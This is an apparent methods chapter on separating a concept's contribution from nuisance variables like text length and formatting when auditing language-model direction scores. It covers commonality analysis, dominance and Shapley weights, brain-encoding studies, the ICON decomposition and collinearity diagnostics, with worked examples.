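*Commonality analysis* reports the overlap as a separate quantity instead of assigning it to whichever predictor was entered first. Nathans, Oswald and Nimon (2012), in *Interpreting Multiple Linear Regression*, trace the method to 1960s work on partitioning variance. Neuroscientists usually call the same calculation *variance partitioning*.

Take two predictors, *A* and *B*. The unique part of each is its gain when it enters last, and the shared part is what remains of the total:

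unique *A* = R²(*A*,*B*) − R²(*B*)

unique *B* = R²(*A*,*B*) − R²(*A*)

shared = R²(*A*,*B*) − unique *A* − unique *B* = R²(*A*) + R²(*B*) − R²(*A*,*B*)

With three predictors, the unique part of *C* is R²(*C*,*L*,*F*) − R²(*L*,*F*), and the other two follow the same pattern. To find what *C* and *L* share with each other but not with *F*, start from *F* alone and add both. R-squared rises by R²(*C*,*L*,*F*) − R²(*F*), and this gain consists of the unique part of *C*, the unique part of *L* and the part that only those two share. Subtracting the two unique parts leaves

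shared *C*-*L* = R²(*C*,*F*) + R²(*L*,*F*) − R²(*F*) − R²(*C*,*L*,*F*)

The part common to all three is whatever the other six leave over:

shared *C*-*L*-*F* = R²(*C*) + R²(*L*) + R²(*F*) − R²(*C*,*L*) − R²(*C*,*F*) − R²(*L*,*F*) + R²(*C*,*L*,*F*)

The whole analysis needs seven regressions. In the example, their R-squared values are .360 for *C*, .250 for *L*, .203 for *F*, .440 for *C* and *L*, .426 for *C* and *F*, .257 for *L* and *F*, and .444 for all three. The part that *C* and *L* share with each other but not with *F* is .426 + .257 − .203 − .444 = .036.

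| Part | Variance in score | Percentage of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to concept | .187 | 42% |
| Unique to length | .018 | 4% |
| Unique to formatting | .004 | 1% |
| Shared by length and formatting | .062 | 14% |
| Shared by concept and length | .036 | 8% |
| Shared by concept and formatting | .003 | 1% |
| Shared by all three | .133 | 30% |
| Total | .444 | 100% |

This table gives the parts needed to calculate the split for any order of entry. When the nuisances enter after the concept, they add .018 + .004 + .062 = .084 to the explained variance. The concept adds .173 less when it enters last than when it enters first, which equals, apart from rounding, the sum of the three shared parts that involve it.

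The table also shows that testing nuisance variables one at a time can understate their combined contribution. Dropping length from the regression lowers explained variance by only .018, and dropping formatting lowers it by only .004. Dropping both lowers it by .084, because length and formatting explain much of the same variance.

With *p* predictors, there are 2^*p* − 1 parts: 15 for four predictors, 31 for five, and 2,047 for a label and ten covariates. Parts shared by several predictors are also hard to describe. LeBel, Jain and Huth (2021), in *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, used five sets of language features to predict brain activity and judged a full five-way partition uninterpretable. They instead reported the five unique parts and a series of two-way partitions. An auditor can simplify in a similar way by treating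 all the nuisances as one block. In the example, this gives .187 unique to the concept, .084 unique to the nuisances and .173 shared.

### What the shared part means

It is tempting to read shared variance as a single blended signal in which the direction confuses the concept with length. The algebra does not support that reading. Leave formatting aside and write the regression of the score on two standardized predictors with weights *b*_C and *b*_L, where *r* is the correlation between the predictors. The residual of each predictor given the other has variance 1 − *r*², so

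unique *C* = *b*_C²(1 − *r*²)

unique *L* = *b*_L²(1 − *r*²)

shared = *r*²(*b*_C² + *b*_L²) + 2*b*_C *b*_L *r*

In the example, the weights are .48 and .31 and *r* is .40, which gives unique parts of .190 and .080 and a shared part of .170. About 70% of the shared part comes from its last term, 2*b*_C *b*_L *r*. That term is positive because texts with a high label also tend to be long, and label and length each raise the score. The shared part therefore depends on the choice of texts as well as on the direction. It would be zero for a new set of texts in which label and length were uncorrelated, even if the direction stayed the same.

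Two predictors can share explained variance even when one of them has no weight. If the score depended only on the concept, with a weight of .60, length entered alone would still explain (.60 × .40)², or .058, of the variance, all of it shared with the concept.

These data alone can't determine whether the shared variance should be credited to the concept or to length. As with the sycophancy ratings in *The Granularity Gap*, the label may correlate with length because flattery takes more words or because raters mistake length for flattery. One could reasonably credit the overlap to the concept in the first case and to length in the second, but the commonality table would be identical in both. Choosing between them requires outside information, such as how the replies were produced or how padding them affects the labels.

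Shared variance is also different from an interaction. An interaction exists if, for example, length affects the score more in flattering texts than in honest ones. To detect it, the analyst must add a product term to the regression, whereas shared variance appears in an additive model whenever the predictors correlate.

### Negative shared variance

The shared part can be negative. In the earlier suppression example, where a nuisance *V* improved the fit without correlating with the score, R-squared is .160 for the label, 0 for *V* and .213 for both. The parts are

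unique *C* = .213 − 0 = .213

unique *V* = .213 − .160 = .053

shared = .160 + 0 − .213 = −.053

The shared part can be negative because it is a difference between R-squared values, not a variance. A negative value means only that the two predictors explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone. In the formula with weights, this happens when 2*b*_C *b*_L *r* is negative and larger in magnitude than the first term. With the example's weights of .53 and −.27 and its correlation of .50 between label and nuisance, the first term is .089 and the second is −.142, so the shared part is −.053. The usual diagram of overlapping circles cannot show this case because an area cannot be negative.

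Suppression can also make entering the nuisance variables first the less conservative choice. Here the label explains .160 of the variance if it enters first and .213 if it enters last, so adjusting for the nuisance variables increases its share. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, a study of human visual cortex, includes a warning that suppression can raise the joint R-squared and so inflate the variance attributed uniquely to a model.

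Negative parts also appear in published tables. *Emotion and expertise*, a study of how listeners perceive emotion in music, used three cues to predict how positive a piece sounded: attack rate (how fast the notes come), mode (major or minor) and pitch height. Together the cues explained .833 of the variance. The part shared by attack rate and pitch height was −.018, with a bootstrap interval that excluded zero, and the part common to all three cues was −.025. Both are small compared with the .335 that attack rate and mode shared. Mode would account for .703 of the variance if entered first but only .324 if entered last, so a hierarchical regression on real data can be as sensitive to order as the constructed example.

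Nathans and colleagues recommend commonality analysis whenever an analyst suspects suppression, because it identifies the predictors involved. Merging blocks can still hide a negative part, since a larger positive overlap elsewhere in the merged block may cancel it.

### Word rate and the brain

The nuisance audit has a well-developed parallel in research on language models and the brain. People listen to or read a text while a scanner or implanted electrodes record their brain activity. Researchers feed the same text to a language model and regress the brain responses on the model's activations. The brain response corresponds to the direction score, the activations to the concept label, and low-level features to the nuisances. A typical low-level feature is *word rate*, the number of words in each interval of recording.

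Many of these studies enter the nuisance variables first. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) fits a baseline of sound features and word rate, then subtracts its R-squared from that of a joint model. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) regresses word rate out of surprisal (how unexpected each word is in context) and uses only the residual as a predictor. Both methods attribute the variance that word rate shares with the predictors of interest to word rate.

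The overlap can be nearly everything. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed three datasets that earlier researchers had used to argue that language models process text in a brain-like way. They took the activations of GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and calculated what percentage of the variance it explained was shared with a simple baseline:

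percentage shared = 100 × [1 − (R²(baseline and model) − R²(baseline)) / R²(model)]

| Data | Baseline | Percentage of GPT2-XL's explained variance shared | Where GPT2-XL improved on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, short passages | Sentence position, word rate, static word vectors | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) |
| Electrodes, single sentences | Word position | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
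| Brain scans, stories | Position in story, word rate | Nearly 100% | No regions |

In the constructed example, the same formula gives 1 − .187/.360 = .48, so 48% of the variance the concept label explains is shared with the nuisance variables.

Position and word rate also accounted for over 98% of the variance explained by an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. This is the stronger result, because a random network has learned nothing about English, and earlier researchers had taken its success as a sign that the architecture itself was brain-like. The figures for the trained model are harder to interpret. Static word vectors carry some word meaning, so the first baseline includes more than nuisance variables. In the sentence data, brain activity rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning, so position may be a proxy for comprehension. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge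 that they cannot separate the two. They also note that the percentage becomes unstable when the model explains almost no variance, as in the story data, because the model's R-squared is the denominator.

The same calculation can support a favourable conclusion when the other predictor is something researchers hope to find. In *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, Kolling and Toneva (2026) compared how well two predictors explained the brain activity of seven people who had listened to stories in a scanner. One was LLaMA2-7B, and the other was ratings of each word on 65 properties of meaning, such as colour, motion and pleasantness. Across the whole brain, the language model explained .039 of the variance, the ratings .028 and both together .039. The shared part was .028, which left .011 unique to the language model and .0007 unique to the ratings.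 They conclude that much of the model's fit to the brain is associated with meaning.

That conclusion is plausible, but word rate may account for some of the shared .028. The study summed the ratings over the words in each scan interval, so intervals with more words tend to have higher totals, and none of the three regressions had a separate term for word rate. Variance shared with a variable of interest is open to the same doubts as variance shared with a nuisance variable.

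The study also shows that removing properties one at a time can understate their joint effect. Removing any one of the 65 properties lowered the shared part by about 3% at most. Removing the top 20 together lowered it by 27%, although their separate effects added up to only 17%.

A high percentage also depends on which features researchers include in the baseline. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) found that interpretable features accounted for over 95% of the variance explained by the earliest layers of three speech models, and over 75% even in the latest layers. Because those features ranged from sound frequencies to grammar and word meaning, the result doesn't show that acoustic nuisances account for most of the fit.

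### Held-out R-squared and clipping

Brain studies rarely use ordinary R-squared, because a regression with thousands of activation coordinates can fit its own data almost perfectly. Researchers instead fit the weights on one part of the data and test them on another:

R²(held-out) = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*_train)²

Both sums run over the test data, *ŷ* is the prediction, and *ȳ*_train is the mean of the training data. The value is negative if the predictions are worse than guessing that mean.

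Some studies, including Kolling and Toneva's, use the squared correlation between prediction and outcome. This equals R-squared for ordinary least squares on its own training data, but on new data the two can differ even in sign. For example, if predictions have the same mean as the outcome, correlate with it at .30 and have .7 times its standard deviation, the squared correlation is .09, but the held-out R-squared is 2(.7)(.30) − .7² = −.07, because the predictions vary too much for so weak a correlation.

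Adding a predictor can never lower ordinary R-squared, but it can lower held-out R-squared when the larger model overfits. A unique part can then be negative, which is impossible with ordinary R-squared and has nothing to do with suppression. Researchers deal with such values in several ways:

- Shimizu and colleagues set negative R-squared values to zero, on the grounds that a negative variance has no interpretation.
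- Hadidi and colleagues average over each participant's recording sites first and then set negative averages to zero. They also raise the joint model's R-squared to that of the language model alone if it falls below it.
- LeBel and colleagues adjust all the R-squared values by the smallest amounts that make every unique and shared part zero or more.

Clipping negative R-squared values to zero introduces its own upward bias. Suppose a predictor has no real effect, and its held-out R-squared varies across voxels around a mean of zero with a standard deviation of .02. Clipping each voxel before averaging raises the mean to about .008, which is larger than some of the unique effects that these studies report. Averaging before clipping, as Hadidi and colleagues do, greatly reduces this bias.

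The adjustment that LeBel and colleagues use has a different drawback. It treats a negative shared part as noise, so it would erase a real effect in the suppression example, where the R-squared values are exact. The values for the label alone, the nuisance alone and both together would change from .160, 0 and .213 to .178, .018 and .196. The shared part would become zero, as intended, but the label's unique part would drop from .213 to .178 and the nuisance's from .053 to .018.

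Such repairs are much less necessary in an audit with three predictors and several hundred texts, because R-squared shrinks little on new data at that size. If the auditor uses held-out values, the report should give them unclipped, with their intervals, so that readers can tell whether a negative value is reliable or just noise around zero.

How the auditor splits the data can matter more than clipping. Hadidi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no language and represented only which moments were close together in time. It matched or outperformed GPT2-XL when they assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, which put neighbouring sentences from the same passage in both sets. Its predictive power fell to zero when they kept whole passages together. Replies to the same prompt resemble each other in a similar way, so they belong in the same fold.

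## Dominance analysis of concept and nuisance predictors

In the constructed example, the concept label gets 81% of the explained variance if it enters the regression first and 42% if it enters last. An analyst with no reason to prefer one order can try them all, and David Budescu proposed a systematic way to do so in *Dominance Analysis* (1993). The method fits a regression on every subset of the predictors and records how much R-squared rises when each predictor joins each subset. In Budescu's original definition, one predictor dominates another if it raises R-squared more than the other does when added to every subset that contains neither. This doesn't always produce a ranking, and it doesn't divide the explained variance among the predictors. In 2003 Razia Azen and Budescu added less strict kinds of dominance and numerical measures to go with them.

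### Three kinds of dominance

Let *A* and *B* be two predictors and *T* any subset, possibly empty, of the remaining predictors. The gain from adding *A* to *T* is R²(*T*, *A*) − R²(*T*).

- *A* has *complete dominance* over *B* if its gain is larger than that of *B* for every *T*.
- For *conditional dominance*, average the gains from *A* over all subsets of the same size that lack *A*, including those that contain *B*, and do the same for *B*. The average for *A* must be larger at every size.
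- For *general dominance*, average these averages over the sizes. This gives each predictor one number, its *general dominance weight*, and *A* needs only the larger weight.

Luchman (2024) points out in *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis* that complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but neither implication holds in reverse. Often neither of two predictors completely dominates the other, because each does better in some subsets. General dominance ranks every pair that is not exactly tied, so it can produce a ranking where the stricter tests do not.

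With only three predictors, *A*, *B* and *D*, complete and conditional dominance are equivalent. Complete dominance between *A* and *B* requires comparing their gains when each enters first and when each is added to *D* alone. When they are added to *D*, their gains differ by R²(*A*, *D*) − R²(*B*, *D*), which is also the difference when each enters last. Conditional dominance compares the predictors in first and last place, so it covers both requirements. With four or more predictors, *A* can have a larger average gain than *B* at every model size but a smaller gain when added to a particular subset.

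### The seven regressions of the example

The commonality analysis already required all seven regressions of the constructed example. Subtracting their R-squared values from one another gives every gain:

| Already in the regression | Gain from concept | Gain from length | Gain from formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .360 | .250 | .203 |
| Concept | | .080 | .066 |
| Length | .190 | | .007 |
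| Formatting | .223 | .054 | |
| Both other predictors | .187 | .018 | .004 |
| Average with one other predictor | .207 | .067 | .036 |
| General dominance weight | .251 | .112 | .081 |

For length, the average of .080 and .054 is .067, and the general dominance weight is the mean of .250, .067 and .018, or .112. The weights for the three predictors add up to .444. The concept's share of the explained variance is 57%, length's is 25% and formatting's is 18%.

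The concept label completely dominates length, since it explains more variance alone (.360 against .250) and adds more when formatting is already in the model (.223 against .054). Length completely dominates formatting by a much smaller margin, both alone (.250 against .203) and when added to the concept label (.080 against .066). A different sample of texts could reverse this second ranking, and Azen and Budescu recommend bootstrapping to check the stability of such rankings.

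This table supports matching on length first when rebuilding the direction on better texts. Formatting adds only .007 to a regression that already contains length, so matching on formatting as well would gain little as long as length and formatting stay as closely correlated as they are here.

A small change to the example shows how general dominance differs from the stricter kinds. Suppose the label correlates with length at .50 instead of .40 and with formatting at .30 instead of .35, with the other correlations unchanged. Length alone still explains more variance than formatting alone (.250 against .203). But length adds only .0002 to a regression that already includes the other two predictors, while formatting adds .027, so neither completely or conditionally dominates the other. Length still generally dominates formatting, with a weight of .101 against .091. An auditor who reported only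 these weights would name length as the main nuisance, although a regression on the label and formatting fits almost as well without it.

Printing the averages by subset size also helps reveal suppression. A predictor's average gain usually falls as the subsets grow, because other predictors have already explained part of what it explains. Nathans and colleagues describe how a rising average reveals suppression. In the earlier suppression example, the gain from the nuisance is 0 when it is entered alone and .053 when it is entered after the label. Its general dominance weight, .027, does not show this increase.

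### The Shapley value of R-squared

Averaging a predictor's gain over all orders of entry also gives its general dominance weight. The example has six orders. The concept label enters first in two of them, gaining .360, and last in two, gaining .187. In the other two it enters second, gaining .190 after length and .223 after formatting. The mean of the six gains is again .251.

In symbols, with *p* predictors and |*T*| the number of predictors in *T*,

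weight of *A* = Σ [ |*T*|! (*p* − |*T*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ R²(*T*, *A*) − R²(*T*) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets *T* that do not contain *A*. The first bracket is the fraction of all *p*! orders in which exactly the members of *T* come before *A*. It also equals 1/*p* divided by the number of subsets of that size, which is why averaging within sizes and then over sizes gives the same answer. Within any single order, the gains add up to the full R-squared, so their averages do too.

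This formula is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are predictors and the winnings are R-squared. It has several names because researchers in different fields kept rediscovering it. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) traces it to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, whose initials give the common name LMG. The paper then follows it through "hierarchical partitioning" in 1991, dominance analysis in 1993 and an explicitly game-theoretic version in 2001.

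With two predictors, the Shapley value splits their shared variance equally, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. Applied to the commonality table, the same rule gives each predictor its unique part, half of every part it shares with one other predictor, and a third of the part common to all three. The concept label therefore receives .187 + .036/2 + .003/2 + .133/3, or .251. Dominance analysis adds no information to commonality analysis, only this rule for dividing the overlap equally.

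In machine learning, Shapley values usually divide up a single prediction. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026) note in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* that such values don't decompose a measure of fit, as dominance analysis does. Ordinary R-squared is no longer the natural measure of fit when the outcome is 0/1, as in the TruthfulQA audit. For these regressions, they recommend McFadden's pseudo-R-squared, which is based on the likelihood, equals 0 for a model without predictors and cannot exceed 1. Shapley values computed from the raw log-likelihood also rank the predictors correctly, but they don't add up to the total because the log-likelihood doesn't start at 0.

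### Computing cost and relative weights

A full analysis of *p* predictors needs 2^*p* − 1 regressions. Nathans and colleagues give the count as 1,023 for ten predictors and 32,767 for fifteen. With thirty it passes a billion. Researchers who have many predictors therefore often use *relative weights*, an approximation that Johnson published in 2000. It has three steps:

1. Replace the predictors with the set of uncorrelated variables that lies closest to them in the least-squares sense.
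2. Square the correlation of each new variable with the outcome. Because the new variables are uncorrelated, these squares add up to R-squared.
3. Divide each square among the original predictors in proportion to their squared correlations with that new variable.

In the constructed example, relative weights are .257 for the concept label, .108 for length and .079 for formatting, close to the general dominance weights of .251, .112 and .081. The two methods agree exactly with two predictors, but *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) explains that they generally differ with three or more.

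The best-known fault of relative weights is that they tend to level out differences when the predictors mostly vary together. As a mild example, suppose three predictors correlate with one another at .90 and the score depends only on the first, with a weight of .60. General dominance gives them .160, .100 and .100, while relative weights give .156, .102 and .102, which narrows the gap between the first and the others from .061 to .054. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, derive the extra shrinkage for equally correlated predictors and find in simulations that a corrected version of an older alternative measure often does better when one principal component dominates.

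Researchers also dispute whether relative weights have any theoretical basis. Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the derivation is flawed and that researchers should stop using the method. Chang and Chen reply that the method can be judged by how well it approximates general dominance, without relying on the original derivation. This is a reasonable defence of an approximation, but it depends entirely on simulations, and Chang and Chen's 2025 paper finds serious defects in an influential earlier set. The code for those simulations could generate impossible correlation matrices, and they covered only a small part of the range of possible predictors and outcomes.

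A nuisance audit rarely needs to approximate dominance statistics. With ten predictors and a few hundred texts, a laptop can quickly fit all 1,023 regressions, one for each nonempty subset of predictors, and compute the statistics exactly.

### Splitting and merging nuisances

With general dominance, the auditor doesn't have to choose an order of entry but must still decide what counts as one predictor. *Revenue-based Attribution Modeling for Online Advertising* (2017) notes that dominance analysis can compare groups of variables as well as single ones. If the auditor treats length and formatting as one block, only two orders remain. The concept label adds .360 when entered first and .187 when entered last, so its weight averages to .274 instead of .251.

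An auditor can also lower the concept's weight by adding a redundant predictor. Suppose the regression includes both token count and word count, which are so highly correlated that word count is in effect a copy of token count. R-squared does not change, but the concept's weight falls to .234.

| Predictors, separated by semicolons | Concept's weight | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Concept; length and formatting as one block | .274 | 62% |
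| Concept; length; formatting | .251 | 57% |
| Concept; length; copy of length; formatting | .234 | 53% |

The rule of equal division explains the pattern. The largest overlap, .133, is common to the concept label, length and formatting. The label receives half of it when the nuisances form a block, a third when they enter separately, and a quarter when length enters twice. More copies of length would push the label's weight towards .189. Conversely, entering two nearly identical ratings of the concept from two judges raises their combined weight to .280.

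None of these changes affects the scores, the texts or the regression's predictions, and they can be unintentional. An auditor who lists bullets, headings, bold text and punctuation separately to be thorough will report a smaller share for the concept than one who adds them up into a formatting total.

Grouping the nuisances into one block is better for measuring how much of the score reflects the concept and how much reflects nuisances of any kind, because adding a redundant covariate to the block doesn't change the result. The concept's weight is then the average of its contributions when entered before and after the block in the hierarchical regression, so readers who have both figures can calculate it. Deciding which nuisance to match on first requires analyzing the nuisances separately. An audit that reports a single percentage should state the grouping beside it and fix that grouping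 in the analysis plan.

### Objections to the weights

Grömping discusses the objection that a predictor with a regression coefficient of zero can still receive a share of the explained variance. In the earlier case where the score depends only on the concept, length alone explains .058 of the variance, so its general dominance weight is .029, or 8% of the explained variance. A direction whose scores do not depend on length would therefore appear slightly contaminated by it.

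Barry Feldman designed *proportional marginal variance decomposition* (PMVD) to prevent this. It also averages over orders of entry, but gives more weight to orders in which the strongest predictors come first. A predictor with a regression weight of zero always receives a share of zero. In the constructed example, PMVD assigns .310 to the concept, .115 to length and .019 to formatting. The concept's share of the explained variance rises from 57% to 70%, and formatting's drops from 18% to 4%.

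Grömping replies that a predictor with zero weight in the regression can still influence the score. Suppose the prompt template determines both length and formatting, which in turn raise the score. In a regression with all three, the template's weight is zero because length and formatting account for its whole effect. Changing the template would still change the score, so a rule that gives the template no share would mislead anyone choosing what to change. If length instead influenced the template, a share of zero would be right. The regression is the same in both cases, so Grömping regards the more even division as a precaution when the direction of influence is unknown.

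This is a good defence when the aim is to find what ultimately moves the score. It is weaker when the question is whether the direction itself responds to length, because a nuisance that merely accompanies the concept should then get no share. The regression weight or the squared semipartial correlation is more relevant to that question. Grömping also found that PMVD varies considerably more from sample to sample when the predictors correlate positively, as nuisances tend to.

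The average also includes regressions that no auditor believes. The concept label's weight of .251 is the mean of .360, .207 and .187, and the .360, nearly half of the sum, comes from a regression that leaves out the nuisance variables. Someone who accepts that length and formatting belong in the regression has little reason to count what the label explains without them. Luchman makes the related point that dominance analysis assumes the analyst has already settled which predictors belong in the model.

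The weights also don't predict what an intervention would do. *The Importance of Variable Importance* (Coleman, 2022) proposes Shapley shares as a measure of practical effect and discusses using them to plan interventions, but they can be far from the actual effects. In the constructed example, keeping only texts of one length lowers the variance of the score by .250 if the variables are jointly normal. Padding every text to the same length without changing its label or formatting lowers the variance by .178 if the regression weights are causal. Length's general dominance weight is only .112. Grömping also warns that changing one predictor may alter its correlations with the others, on which all the shares depend.

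### ICON: a test against known answers

Most evidence on importance measures concerns how well they agree with one another. In *Determining Predictor Importance In Multiple Regression Under Varied Correlational And Distributional Conditions*, Whittaker, Fouladi and Williams (2002) instead simulated data in which one predictor was the most important and recorded how often each of eight methods identified it. Budescu's and Johnson's methods outperformed the commonly used ones. However, identifying the most important predictor is easier than accurately estimating each predictor's share of importance.

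Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested the shares, using neural networks that classify images. A simulator drew pictures of simple shapes from sixteen attributes, which set the shapes' position, colour and brightness. It also generated a yes-or-no outcome and a pool of 100 concepts, which fell into five groups:

- two confounders, which influenced both the image and the outcome
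- 13 concepts that influenced only the image
- three that influenced only the outcome
- 60 that influenced neither, but correlated at .2, .4 or .6 with a concept that influenced the image
- 22 that were unrelated to everything

Rane and colleagues trained 90 networks to predict the outcome from the image, covering six strengths of the causal links, five network sizes and three random seeds. They then measured each concept's true importance by changing it in the simulator and calculating the share of variance in a layer's activations that the change explained. This share is exactly zero for 85 of the 100 concepts, because changing them cannot alter the image.

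Each method received 500 test images, 30 of the concepts, and the outcome. Four of the seven baselines were standard measures: marginal R-squared (each concept alone), standardized regression weights, Shapley R-squared (general dominance), and "partial R-squared" (actually the squared semipartial correlation). The other three were a linear probe and two measures based on concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to a concept.

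The eighth method, ICON, was the paper's own. It first uses partial least squares to find combinations of concepts that covary strongly with the layer's activations. Within each combination, it enters the concepts into a regression in order of the size of their weights, starting with the largest. The regression therefore assigns the strongest concept all the variance it shares with weaker ones.

Each method's scores were rescaled to add up to one. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the rescaled scores and the true shares, so zero is a perfect match and one is complete disagreement.

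| Layer | ICON's error | Error of a leading baseline | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | .34 | .52 | Marginal R-squared |
| Second from last | .22 | .39 | Squared semipartial |
| Final output, one number | .15 | .14 | Squared semipartial |

The baselines in the first two rows were the best of the seven, so Shapley R-squared had an error of at least .52 and .39 in those layers. There, 65% to 79% of the baselines' error came from the confounders and from concepts that merely correlated with a real cause. As that correlation rose from 0 to .6, the importance assigned to irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 16 with marginal R-squared and at most 1.2 with ICON. It did not grow in this way with the squared semipartial correlation, but it was already three to seven times as high as with ICON when the concepts were uncorrelated with a real cause. Chance probably explains much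 of this excess, since every useless predictor raises R-squared a little in a small sample, and rescaling the scores magnifies these gains wherever the true ones are small. In the second-to-last layer, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while the squared semipartial needed about 5,000 to match ICON's accuracy.

A direction score is one number per text, so its closest parallel is the final output, where the squared semipartial correlation did slightly better than ICON. Results for whole layers do not necessarily carry over to a single score. Azen and Budescu (2006), in *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models*, prove that dominance for one outcome does not imply dominance for several outcomes together, or vice versa.

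For a single score, ICON reduces to a hierarchical regression that enters predictors in order of their raw correlation with the score. In the constructed example, it would assign .360 to the concept, .080 to length and .004 to formatting, which is the split most favourable to the concept. If length had correlated with the score at .61 instead of .50, it would have entered first and been credited with all the shared variance. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms when screening for many concepts. In a nuisance audit, it could hide a nuisance variable's contribution when the concept label correlates slightly more strongly with the score.

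The simulation also leaves out correlated causes, which make nuisance audits difficult. The attributes and concepts that influenced the images were all independent of one another. Under those conditions, it is usually right to assign shared variance to the strongest predictor, or to ignore it, as the squared semipartial does. But length and formatting may both affect a direction score, and in the example they overlap so heavily that their squared semipartials miss most of what they jointly explain. Dividing shared variance equally could have done better in a test with correlated causes.

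Two further experiments used real images. In the first, Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope-lens artefact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and trained ten classifiers. ICON's relative importance for the artefact in the final output rose from about 0% to 43%. They then audited the classifier trained without the artefact, using test sets in which artefact and melanoma correlated at .30 to .94. The artefact's relative importance stayed below 1% with ICON but reached 12% with the linear probe. This experiment compared ICON only with the probe and the concept activation vectors, so it provides no evidence against dominance analysis or semipartial correlations.

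The second experiment used brain scans, for which nobody knows the true shares. ICON attributed a model's predictions of binge drinking mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the model on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, with chance at 50%. Retraining could have contradicted ICON's attribution, so this result supports ICON more strongly than agreement with another importance measure would.

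Rane and colleagues tested their own method on a simulator that several of them had built, using an error measure they chose. But they reported the layer where a baseline won and published their code, and the method's advantage in hidden layers is large enough that modest changes to the set-up would probably not erase it. That advantage was measured in small image classifiers, and no comparable test exists for direction scores in language models. One could build such a test by generating texts in which concept, length and formatting vary by design and are correlated to a known degree, then checking which measure recovers their effects on the score.

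## Collinearity among nuisances and between nuisance and concept

*Collinearity* is correlation among the predictors of a regression, such as the .80 between length and formatting in the constructed example. It makes the separate weights uncertain, but it doesn't bias least squares or lower R-squared. Overlap between two nuisances hardly affects the estimate for the concept, which is the one the auditor wants, whereas overlap between a nuisance and the concept label makes that estimate more uncertain.

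### Measuring the overlap

Regress one predictor on all the others and call the resulting R-squared *R*ᵢ². The predictor's *variance inflation factor* (VIF) is

VIFᵢ = 1 / (1 − *R*ᵢ²)

It appears as a multiplier in the formula for the sampling variance of a regression weight:

Var(*b*ᵢ) = [σ² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*ᵢ)²] × VIFᵢ

Here σ² is the variance of the errors, and the sum runs over all texts. A VIF of 4 quadruples the variance of the estimated coefficient and so doubles its standard error.

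*Reading Multiple Regression from an Ellipsoid Inscribed in the Unit Hypercube* (2026) gives a shortcut for finding the VIFs, which are the diagonal entries of the inverse of the predictors' correlation matrix. In the example they are 1.2 for the concept label, 2.9 for length and 2.8 for formatting. The paper also proves that a standardized weight can't exceed √R² × √VIF in absolute value, where R² comes from the full regression. For length the limit is .67 × 1.71 = 1.14, so a standardized weight above 1 is not necessarily a mistake. Dividing a squared standardized weight by its VIF gives the squared semipartial correlation. For the concept, .47² / 1.19 gives .187, as before.

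The *condition number* describes the whole set of predictors at once:

κ = μ_max / μ_min

The μ's are the singular values of the predictor table. They measure how widely the texts spread along its orthogonal directions. If some weighted sum of the predictors barely varies, μ_min is close to zero and κ is large. With standardized predictors, κ is the square root of the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. In the example, this is √(2.06 / .198), or 3.2.

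The condition number depends on how the columns are scaled and centred, which doesn't affect the VIF as defined above. Liao and Valliant (2012), in *Condition Indexes and Variance Decompositions for Diagnosing Collinearity*, point out that shrinking the units of one column can make κ arbitrarily large, so analysts first scale the columns to equal length. Statisticians still disagree about whether to centre the columns by subtracting their means. In a regression with an intercept and a single covariate, a token count with mean 300 and standard deviation 50, the condition number is 12 without centring and 1 with it. Centring makes more sense for an audit, which concerns differences between texts.

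### The rule of 10

Many researchers treat a VIF above 10 as a sign of a problem. O'Brien (2007), in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*, finds this rule in several textbooks, and also notes a stricter cutoff of 5 and a software manual that mentions 30. Jeng (2023), in *Why a Variance Inflation Factor of 10 Is Not an Ideal Cutoff*, found proposed cutoffs from 2 to 10, with no agreement on which to use.

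O'Brien's objection is that the VIF is only one of several factors in the variance formula. A large sample or a small error variance can more than compensate for it, as three hypothetical regressions show:

| VIF | R-squared of the regression | Cases | t-statistic of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | .40 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 20 | .90 | 397 | 3.67 |
| 40 | .95 | 1,585 | 7.35 |

The two regressions that violate the rule estimate the weight more precisely than the one that satisfies it. O'Brien argues that a high VIF is no reason to doubt a confidence interval that is narrow enough for the purpose, because the interval already accounts for the collinearity.

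The argument is correct, but nuisance audits will seldom have an R-squared as high as .90. With an R-squared of .40, the t-statistic in the second row would be only 1.5. Auditors have to rely on large samples instead, which are more practical when labels are easy to obtain.

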